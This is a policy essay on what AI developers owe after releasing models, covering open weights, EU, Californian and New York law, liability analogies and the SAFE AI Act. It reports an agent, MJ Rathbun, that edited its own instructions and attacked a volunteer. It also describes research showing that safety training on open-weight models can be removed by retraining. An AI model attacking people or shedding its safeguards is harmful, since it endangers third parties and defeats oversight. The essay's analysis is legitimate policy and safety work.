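A developer can still warn people about a model after publishing its weights, because warnings don't require control of the model or even a list of its users. The developer can put a notice on the download page, and it can also warn people who never downloaded the weights. If it discovers that the model is good at breaking into a particular kind of hospital software, for example, it should tell the software's maker and the hospitals that use it.

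The duty to correct a model depends on whom the fault endangers. *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), by the founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, describes how Drupal's security team deals with flaws. The team keeps a flaw secret while it prepares a repair, then publishes the repair and tells website owners to install it. Owners have good reason to do so because the flaw puts their own websites at risk. Similarly, a clinic that uses an open-weight model that gives wrong drug doses will want the corrected version. But a safeguard against misuse restrains the person who would have to install it, so someone who uses a model to write fraudulent emails will keep the old version.

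A developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop the copies other people run. Its duty to stop a dangerous model becomes a duty to protect people by the next best means, most of which it has to carry out in advance.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test what the model could do for someone trying to misuse it. In August 2025, before publishing two models called gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI already offered as a service and had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. That was reasonable evidence for releasing the weights at the time. But published weights stay available while other people's methods of training and using them improve, so a test in 2025 cannot show the most that someone could do with the same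 weights in 2028.

Staged release gives a developer more evidence before it commits to publishing a model's weights. The developer can offer the model first to selected testers, then to the public from its own computers, and publish the weights some months later. If something goes wrong before then, it can still withdraw the model. But from this trial the developer learns only how people behave while the safeguards are in place, so it also has to test versions without them.

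Delay also helps defenders. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models. Defenders can use that time to repair flaws that the advanced models find. If they repaired half of the remaining flaws every two months, an equally capable open-weight model could find about 35% of the flaws after three months, but fewer than 2% after twelve. Real progress would be less even, because some equipment never receives repairs. Mythos 5's release to defenders was an attempt to use this head start.

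### How long built-in safeguards last

Developers would need these substitutes less if they could build safeguards that nobody could remove. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is not yet possible. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards on open-weight models are relatively easy to remove, and that careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest to remove.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in the weights, and later training can undo the refusals. If the developer removes the dangerous material before training, the model never learns it, so anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must find the material and train the model on it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts relevant to biological threats out of the training data for fairly small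 models. The filtered models resisted retraining far better than models protected by earlier methods, and they performed no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it.

Filtering works better for some dangers than for others. A model can do without certain facts about pathogens and still be useful to most people. The ability to break into computers is much harder to filter out, because programmers need nearly the same skills to find and repair flaws. Researchers are also trying to make finished models "unlearn" dangerous abilities permanently, but Bengio and colleagues still list this as a research priority. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore assume that somebody will remove most of the safeguards.

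### What European law requires after release

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from the systems that companies build with them. Suppose a developer publishes a language model, and a software company uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 72, the company must monitor the program's performance for as long as it is in use. The model's developer does not have that duty, even if a fault in the model causes the program's mistakes.

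The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the company to base its monitoring on a written plan. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Most other duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, monitoring and incident reporting have already applied to some of those products since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not yet apply, so it is hard to see how an authority could enforce these duties now.

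Providers also benefit from the timetable if they leave their systems alone. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells its recruitment program in mid-2027 and never improves it may therefore have fewer duties than one that redesigns its program in 2028.

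When another company becomes a high-risk system's provider under Article 25, for example by modifying it, the main duties transfer to that company. Since the amendment, the Act sets out in detail the help the original provider still owes its successor. The original provider must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. If it doesn't, it can now be fined up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover.

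Requiring the original provider to help its successor is a sensible condition for leaving, because a successor cannot supervise a system it does not understand. But the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception protects a developer if someone unexpectedly installs its chatbot in a hospital. It could also tempt developers to put the prohibition in every licence, knowing that some users will ignore it.

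General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate rules. These apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to keep technical documentation up to date, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if it also publishes information on the model's architecture and use. This exemption makes some sense because outsiders can examine the model themselves, but they cannot learn from the weights what the developer tested or which failures it already knows about.

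The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks from their use, and report serious incidents and possible corrections. These duties continue after a developer publishes the weights.

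Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life. After release, they gather information from users, outside researchers and public sources, and reassess the model if the evidence changes. They must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. A developer can do much of this for an open-weight model, but its commitment to protect the weights from theft ends when it publishes them. Meta, then one of the best-known publishers of weights, declined to sign the code in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

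European regulators can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For an open-weight model, that would end official downloads but leave existing copies running. The EU AI Act relies instead on the people who modify and use those copies. However, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 calculations, the threshold would be 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who makes the model dangerous this way would not become its provider.

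The EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent deals with release more directly. From 2 December 2026, nobody may put a system on the market without reasonable safeguards if people could foreseeably use it to make such images without significant technical modification. Providers must also be able to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. How much correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, and the regulation mentions open-source releases as an example. Regulators will probably expect developers to do less to correct a published model than a hosted one. That would be fair only if they also expected stronger safeguards before publication, because otherwise a developer could reduce its duties by choosing a kind of release it cannot correct.

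These rules are even harder to apply to AI agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes stable systems and clearly separate roles. Someone could combine an open-weight model with free agent software on a home computer and let the agent change its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The model's developer and the software's author might never hear of it. An agent that repairs scientific software would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 72 would not require anyone to monitor it.

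### What California and New York require

Two American states have laws on the most advanced models, both focused on transparency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it.

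New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

These duties continue after publication, but they depend on what the developer finds out, so a company that monitors its published model closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. California's definition of an incident also includes unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury. If an open licence lets anyone change the weights, a harmful change might not count as unauthorised, though the incident could still qualify on other grounds, such as killing more than 50 people.

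Neither law requires developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required this, but its final version applied the requirement only to copies under the developer's control. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

### How strict the test before release should be

The Drupal founder argues in his essay that responsibility should follow control. Publishing a model divides control among several parties, so each should answer for its own choices. The developer would answer for training, testing and the decision to publish. A website that distributes the weights would answer for checking the files, and a company that builds a product with the model would answer for what the product can do. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many American states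 a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

This division works well for most accidents. If a company lets an agent delete its customers' records without asking anyone, the company could have prevented the loss much more easily than the model's developer could. Developers also cannot escape responsibility by giving control away, because the essay treats publication as a choice for which they must answer. The division works less well when someone sets out to cause harm. That person controls the misuse and should bear the blame, but will not take precautions to protect others. If there is no product builder in between, the developer's decision to publish may be the last chance for a responsible person to prevent the harm.

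Defenders of publication reply that it lets researchers examine a model without its developer's permission, and lets companies adapt it to their needs and keep their data private. According to an essay on dri.es, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. According to the same essay, if only the largest developers could afford to comply with the rules, the rules might protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

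Publishing a model's weights also protects users if the developer withdraws. Owners of the Argus II implant could not repair it after Second Sight stopped helping them, because the company had kept its designs secret. People who depend on an open-weight model can keep running it after its developer goes bankrupt, and can hire somebody else to improve it. For a translation model, that benefit easily outweighs the developer's loss of the power to stop it.

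Because nobody can reverse publication, though, a developer needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model than before offering it as a service. Suppose a hidden flaw causes the same amount of harm each month. The developer of a hosted model finds and repairs the flaw after one month, but in a published model it causes harm for 24 months, until the model is too outdated to matter. The expected harm from publication is then 24 times as great, so people who would accept a 2.4% chance of such a flaw in the hosted model should accept only a 0.1% chance in the published one. The real difference would be smaller if most users installed a repair, and larger if retraining made the flaw worse.

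Few people in this debate reject testing altogether. The same essay reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The essay argues that a government should be allowed to block publication only if there is clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but expected one to do so eventually.

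Requiring clear evidence of danger puts the burden of proof on the government, which is reasonable for most models. It is harder to defend for a model that is close to having the most dangerous capabilities, because the developer has the weights, the test results and the staff to run more tests. A government could instead require the developer to show that such a model would not make catastrophic harm much easier, even if someone retrained it and removed its safeguards. The operator of a carbon store has a similar burden before it can hand over its site.

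The essay proposes judging each model against closed models and other tools that people can already use. That is fair to the developer, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. But a closed model is a poor comparison, because its developer can still monitor and withdraw it. If each model were instead compared with the latest open-weight model, every developer could truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, and after ten releases the total increase might be large. Regulators could avoid this by also measuring every new model against a fixed limit, such as how much it would help a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

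## Where the comparisons fail for AI

Parents, founders and carbon storage companies are all eventually allowed to withdraw, but under conditions that an AI system may not meet. The table shows the usual position once each creator has stopped supervising or maintaining its creation. A hosted model is one that runs only on computers its developer controls.

| | Retinal implant | Carbon store | Self-driving car | Grown child | Institution | Unchangeable blockchain program | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
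|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the creator still act? | Partly | No, the state does | Only if it still exists | By persuasion | By persuasion | By persuasion | Yes, while it exists | By warnings and new versions |
| Does anyone else know enough to act? | A few clinicians | State inspectors | Few people | The child and others | Its managers | Anyone who can read the code | Hardly anyone | Some researchers |
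| Is there a successor? | Not for support | The state | Another company, if willing | The child | Trustees or members | No | Only if a buyer appears | Whoever runs a copy |
| Is there money? | None set aside | A compulsory contribution | Insurance for injuries | The child's own | Its own assets | None set aside | Only the developer's | None set aside |
| Can it answer for itself? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
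| Can anyone recall it? | Only by surgery | No | Self-driving can be switched off | No | A court can close it | No | Yes | No |
| Does it settle down with time? | No, parts wear out | Yes | No | Usually | No, but people can adapt it | The code does, its uses may not | No | No |

Legislators can supply money and a successor for almost any system, so those rows do not determine whether a creator may leave. That depends mostly on whether the system can be held accountable or becomes safer with time. Parents and founders may leave because grown children and institutions can explain their actions and pay for harm. A storage company may leave because the pressure in its site falls. Current AI models meet neither condition. A model's weights can stay the same for years while people connect it to new tools and find new ways to misuse it.

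A successor must also understand a system to look after it. A developer can leave a hosted model by switching it off, although its customers may suffer. This is not possible with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### A fixed purpose and a defect that engineers can find

Product law works best when a product's purpose is clear. A cultivator breaks up soil, so a court can ask whether its folding wing is likely to fall on a farmer. A general-purpose model may mark essays and also run a company's accounts. Its skill at finding software flaws is useful to a hospital's security staff but dangerous if a thief uses it, so nobody can call that skill a defect without knowing who will use it.

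Faults in a model are also hard to locate. LeMessurier could calculate the load on each brace of the Citicorp tower, and welders could strengthen the joints. A developer usually cannot identify the weights behind a model's misbehaviour, and training the model to stop one behaviour may change others.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) accepts that developers cannot fully anticipate what AI will do. But he thinks existing law can cope with most of the resulting problems, and he would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. That would help a patient harmed by a model that had learned wrong drug doses from a corrupted table, but it would do little for someone harmed by behavior that no particular piece of data explains.

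Product liability may also not cover some ways of releasing or using AI. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan lists open-source release and a developer's internal use of a model among the doctrine's limits.

The duty to warn after a sale carries over well to AI, partly because agents can be copied. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in a million tasks. A developer that tests it on 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If customers then give copies of the agent ten million tasks a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. Much of the evidence about rare faults therefore arrives after release, and a developer that has stopped reading reports will miss it.

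Rapid replacement fits the engineering model less well. The European Union normally expects a product to receive security updates for at least five years, but AI developers often replace a model much sooner. Replacing a faulty hosted model can repair the fault, since every user gets the new model at once. But the new model may fail at tasks the old one did well, and a business that built an agent on the old model has to test the agent again. The developer has withdrawn from one system and released another, so it needs to meet the conditions for both withdrawal and release.

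### A creation that becomes accountable

Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, described several ways courts might treat AI. One was to treat a system as a child, with few rights at first and more as it "matured", while its owner had responsibilities like a parent's.

Granting independence gradually does apply to AI as well as to children. An operator can let an agent draft emails before letting it send them, and make small purchases before large ones. The operator can return to closer supervision if something goes wrong, which is harder for the parent of a teenager.

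Children gain accountability as well as skill as they grow up. An AI agent that has made 10,000 purchases without a mistake has shown that it is competent, but it cannot compensate anyone if the next one goes wrong. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, quoted by the law firm Jones Walker, describe AI systems as "present in effect, absent as subjects of responsibility". Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) summarises a paper that rejects legal personhood for AI and argues that liability must ultimately fall on people or on existing legal persons such as companies. If this is right, a longer record of good behaviour can justify looser supervision, but it cannot release the people responsible for the agent.

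Experience with one copy of a model is evidence about the others because they share the same weights, whereas one child's good behaviour is little evidence of how another child will behave. The copies also share the same weaknesses. A trick that makes one copy reveal a customer's password will probably work on the others, and an attacker can try it on a thousand of them in an afternoon.

An AI agent's good record can become worthless when the model behind it is replaced. If a company puts a new model behind its booking agent, the agent keeps its name, its instructions and its customers' trust, but the record was earned by a model that no longer does the work. Parents deciding how much freedom to give a sixteen-year-old don't have this problem, because the teenager whose record they are judging is the same one who will get the freedom.

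### Members who can amend and courts that can reach

Founders and AI developers both write rules for situations they will not see. A developer may train a model on a set of written principles, and the model applies them in millions of conversations that nobody at the company reads. Solon left Athens because he thought a lawgiver who stays to interpret the laws will end up ruling, which is a fair warning to a company whose rules affect so many people.

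Solon could leave because the Athenians could run the city and, after ten years, change his laws. A hosted model has no citizens who can do the same. Its users can complain or cancel their subscriptions, but only the developer can change or replace the model, and it can do so without asking them. With an open-weight model, people can change only their own copies, so even a majority of users can't stop one person from removing the safeguards.

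Courts can reach a developer more easily than they can reach copies of its model, which may be in many countries. Even an order against the developer may be hard to carry out without its staff. A court can replace hospital trustees who misbehave, because many other people know how to run hospitals. But the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, argues in a model bill on product liability that the leading AI developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

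This dependence on the maker's expertise is a strong reason to require a developer to prepare its successor before leaving. The founders of a charity can leave a short deed and enough money, but a developer would also have to leave its test results, records of known failures and people who can explain them. Carbon storage operators should similarly hand over their raw data and rock samples.

### Employers and agents without intentions

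Some scholars prefer to compare AI with an employee. An employer generally has to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would apply the same rule to AI. A victim gains nothing by suing a machine that owns nothing, but the person behind it can pay, buy insurance and take precautions. Lior argues that comparisons with products, animals, slaves and electronic persons all amount to the same arrangement, in which some human in control has to pay.

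The security expert Bruce Schneier reaches a similar conclusion in *AI and Liability* (2026). He recalls a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount and the airline later argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The passenger won. He points out that companies would have a strong incentive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI if doing so also freed them from liability for mistakes.

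The comparison with employment works well for unpredictable behaviour, because an employer is liable even though it cannot predict everything an employee will do, but it works badly for withdrawal. An employer stops being liable for the later acts of someone who has left the job, which is fair because the former employee is a person whom victims can still sue. If an AI system's employer disappears, victims have nobody to sue. Since Lior places liability on whoever controls the system, a creator could avoid it by giving up control without arranging for anyone to take over.

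The comparison also favours developers that publish their models. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online proposal, would hold Anthropic responsible for any copy of Claude that it runs, even on Google's computers. But someone who runs a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at home would be responsible for what that copy does. This is reasonable if the person gave the copy a reckless task, but less reasonable if the fault was in the weights and the person had no way to find it.

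Two further difficulties concern what counts as an employee's wrong. Employers are usually liable only for acts within the scope of the job, so MJ Rathbun's operator could argue that attacking a volunteer was not part of fixing bugs. That argument is close to the autonomy defence that California has abolished. Courts also normally ask whether the employee was careless, so they would have to decide how a careful AI would have behaved. Ramakrishnan calls this the "baseline problem".

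Ayres and Balkin (2024) note in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many laws depend on what a person intended. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An AI program has no intentions of the human kind, so a company might escape liability by using a program to make the statements. Ayres and Balkin argue that courts require proof of intention mainly to protect the liberty of people, who may stop speaking if they fear being sued over honest mistakes, and that programs have no such liberty to protect.

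They would instead judge the people behind a program by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. Different people can be liable for different things:

- whoever uses the program, for what it does on their behalf
- whoever designed or trained it carelessly, or failed to supervise it
- whoever hosts it for others despite foreseeable risks

Of the comparisons lawyers have proposed, this one fits withdrawal best, because a designer's departure does not make the design any less careless. Ayres and Balkin also think designers have a duty to keep updating their systems as new problems appear. They do not explain how that duty applies to a designer who has lost the power to update, but their approach suggests that a court could ask whether a reasonable designer would have given up that power, and on what terms.

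Ayres and Balkin drop the comparison with a human agent when they discuss false statements by language models. A journalist is supposed to check sources before publishing, but a language model generates text by prediction, so they compare the model to a defectively designed product. Changing comparisons from one question to the next is sensible, but it means that the comparison no longer provides much of the support for their conclusions.

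### Why some lawyers distrust comparisons

The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1926 that metaphors in law, "starting as devices to liberate thought", often end "by enslaving it". He was deciding whether a "parent" company had to pay for an injury to a passenger on its subsidiary's tram. Calling the company a parent had not helped to answer that question, and he ruled that it did not have to pay.

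Lior quotes the warning but thinks lawyers cannot do without analogies. Lior says they should first decide what a rule is for and then choose the comparison that serves that purpose. This is good advice, but it supports much of Cardozo's point, because someone who wants victims to be compensated will choose the employer, while someone who wants to protect new companies may choose the limited liability company. Scherer likewise thought that people's choice among his five analogies would probably depend on how sceptical they were of AI.

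Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, rely less on the comparison with human agents. They use the law of agency to identify what might go wrong, such as an agent exceeding its instructions, and then look to computer science for ways to prevent it. According to The Regulatory Review, they prefer this approach to new rules modelled on human agents. A spending limit built into an agent works whether or not anyone regards the agent as an employee. But technical limits need maintenance, and they do not determine who pays when they fail.

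The safest way to use a comparison is therefore to identify what made leaving acceptable in the familiar case, then check whether the AI system has the same feature. The comparisons with parenthood and carbon storage point to accountability and stability respectively, but neither shows that an AI developer may leave after eighteen or twenty years.

### The SAFE AI Act

The choice of comparison affects who would pay under new laws. On 2 December 2026, three members of the US Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and the commerce secretary could block a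 model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the legislation's sponsors compare AI with other regulated industries. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said that developers should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

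That comparison supports the tests better than the liability rule. Manufacturers are normally liable for defects, but a model can take an unintended action without an identifiable defect. Liability for unintended actions is more like an employer's liability for an employee, or a keeper's for a lion, except that the rule places it on the developer rather than the person running the system. The argument for holding the developer liable is that it knows the most about the model and can do the most to make it safe, but it may know nothing about how an operator has instructed an agent.

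The agent MJ Rathbun ran on models from several companies, so a court would have to work out which model wrote the attack, and then whether the model or the agent's instructions had caused it. Making one developer pay for everything would be simple for the victim but would do little to deter careless operators.

The rule's effect on withdrawal depends on how long the liability lasts. A developer that remains liable after publishing a model's weights has good reason to test the model thoroughly first. If liability ends at publication, developers can escape it by publishing, much as a manufacturer might escape some liability under European law by destroying its key. In either case, injured people would recover little if the developer went bankrupt without insurance or a reserve.

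Other proposals would make it easier to sue developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would help third parties bring claims. A strict liability bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute would give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue, and would cancel contracts that force a developer's customers to cover its losses. The institute argues that AI developers face "almost none of the accountability we demand of far less dangerous activities". It compares AI development with activities such as blasting, for which American courts have long imposed liability without fault. The comparison is useful because liability for blasting does not require a defect in the explosives, but the danger from blasting ends on the day of the explosion.

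The SAFE AI Act is not yet law, and Hashim and colleagues criticise its timetable. The power to halt dangerous models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the Act passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, when many of the models that prompted the Act might no longer be in use.

### Should humans always keep control?

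On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to adopt the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems.

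Burnham's principle most resembles Britain's own rule that a self-driving car must have a responsible company "at all times", and does not rest on a comparison with parents, founders or manufacturers. But unlike the car rule, it refers only to "humans" and does not specify who must be responsible. A developer could satisfy it by handing its model to a competent successor, and arguably by publishing the weights, since a person would control each copy even though nobody could stop them all. Human control can also mean little in practice. MJ Rathbun's operator could have switched the agent off at any moment but left it running for six days.

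The principle is clearer about AI that builds AI. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), the prime minister reads from the institute's letter that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". If an AI ever designed and trained its successor with no human involved, the company would have given up control before the new system existed. None of the familiar comparisons covers this well. Grandparents are not responsible for their grandchildren's upbringing, but only because the parents are. Responsibility would still trace back to the company's decision to let the process run, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require a minimum of human oversight at that stage.

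In the more distant future, people might withdraw by handing decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than they are. Hashim and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and his colleague Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" as superintelligence approaches. This is close to what founders do when they leave citizens the power to amend a constitution, though Altman and Brockman make no comparison in that phrase.

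The comparison with parenthood does not support handing decisions over to a superintelligent AI. Parents do step back when their children become wiser than they are, but grown children gain the right to run their own lives, not their parents', and society can hold them responsible if they do harm. An AI's superior judgement would be a reason to ask for its advice, and perhaps to follow it nearly always, but would not be enough to justify giving up the power to stop following it.

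Giving AI a task such as driving a car is delegation, which is much less drastic. A passenger chooses the destination and can end the journey, and someone else remains responsible for the car. But many small delegations can add up to a transfer of authority. A city might let AI decide parking fines, then school places, then who receives housing. At first, officials could reverse any of these decisions. After ten years, the staff who used to make them would have retired, and the city might still have the legal power to overrule the AI but no one who could do its work.
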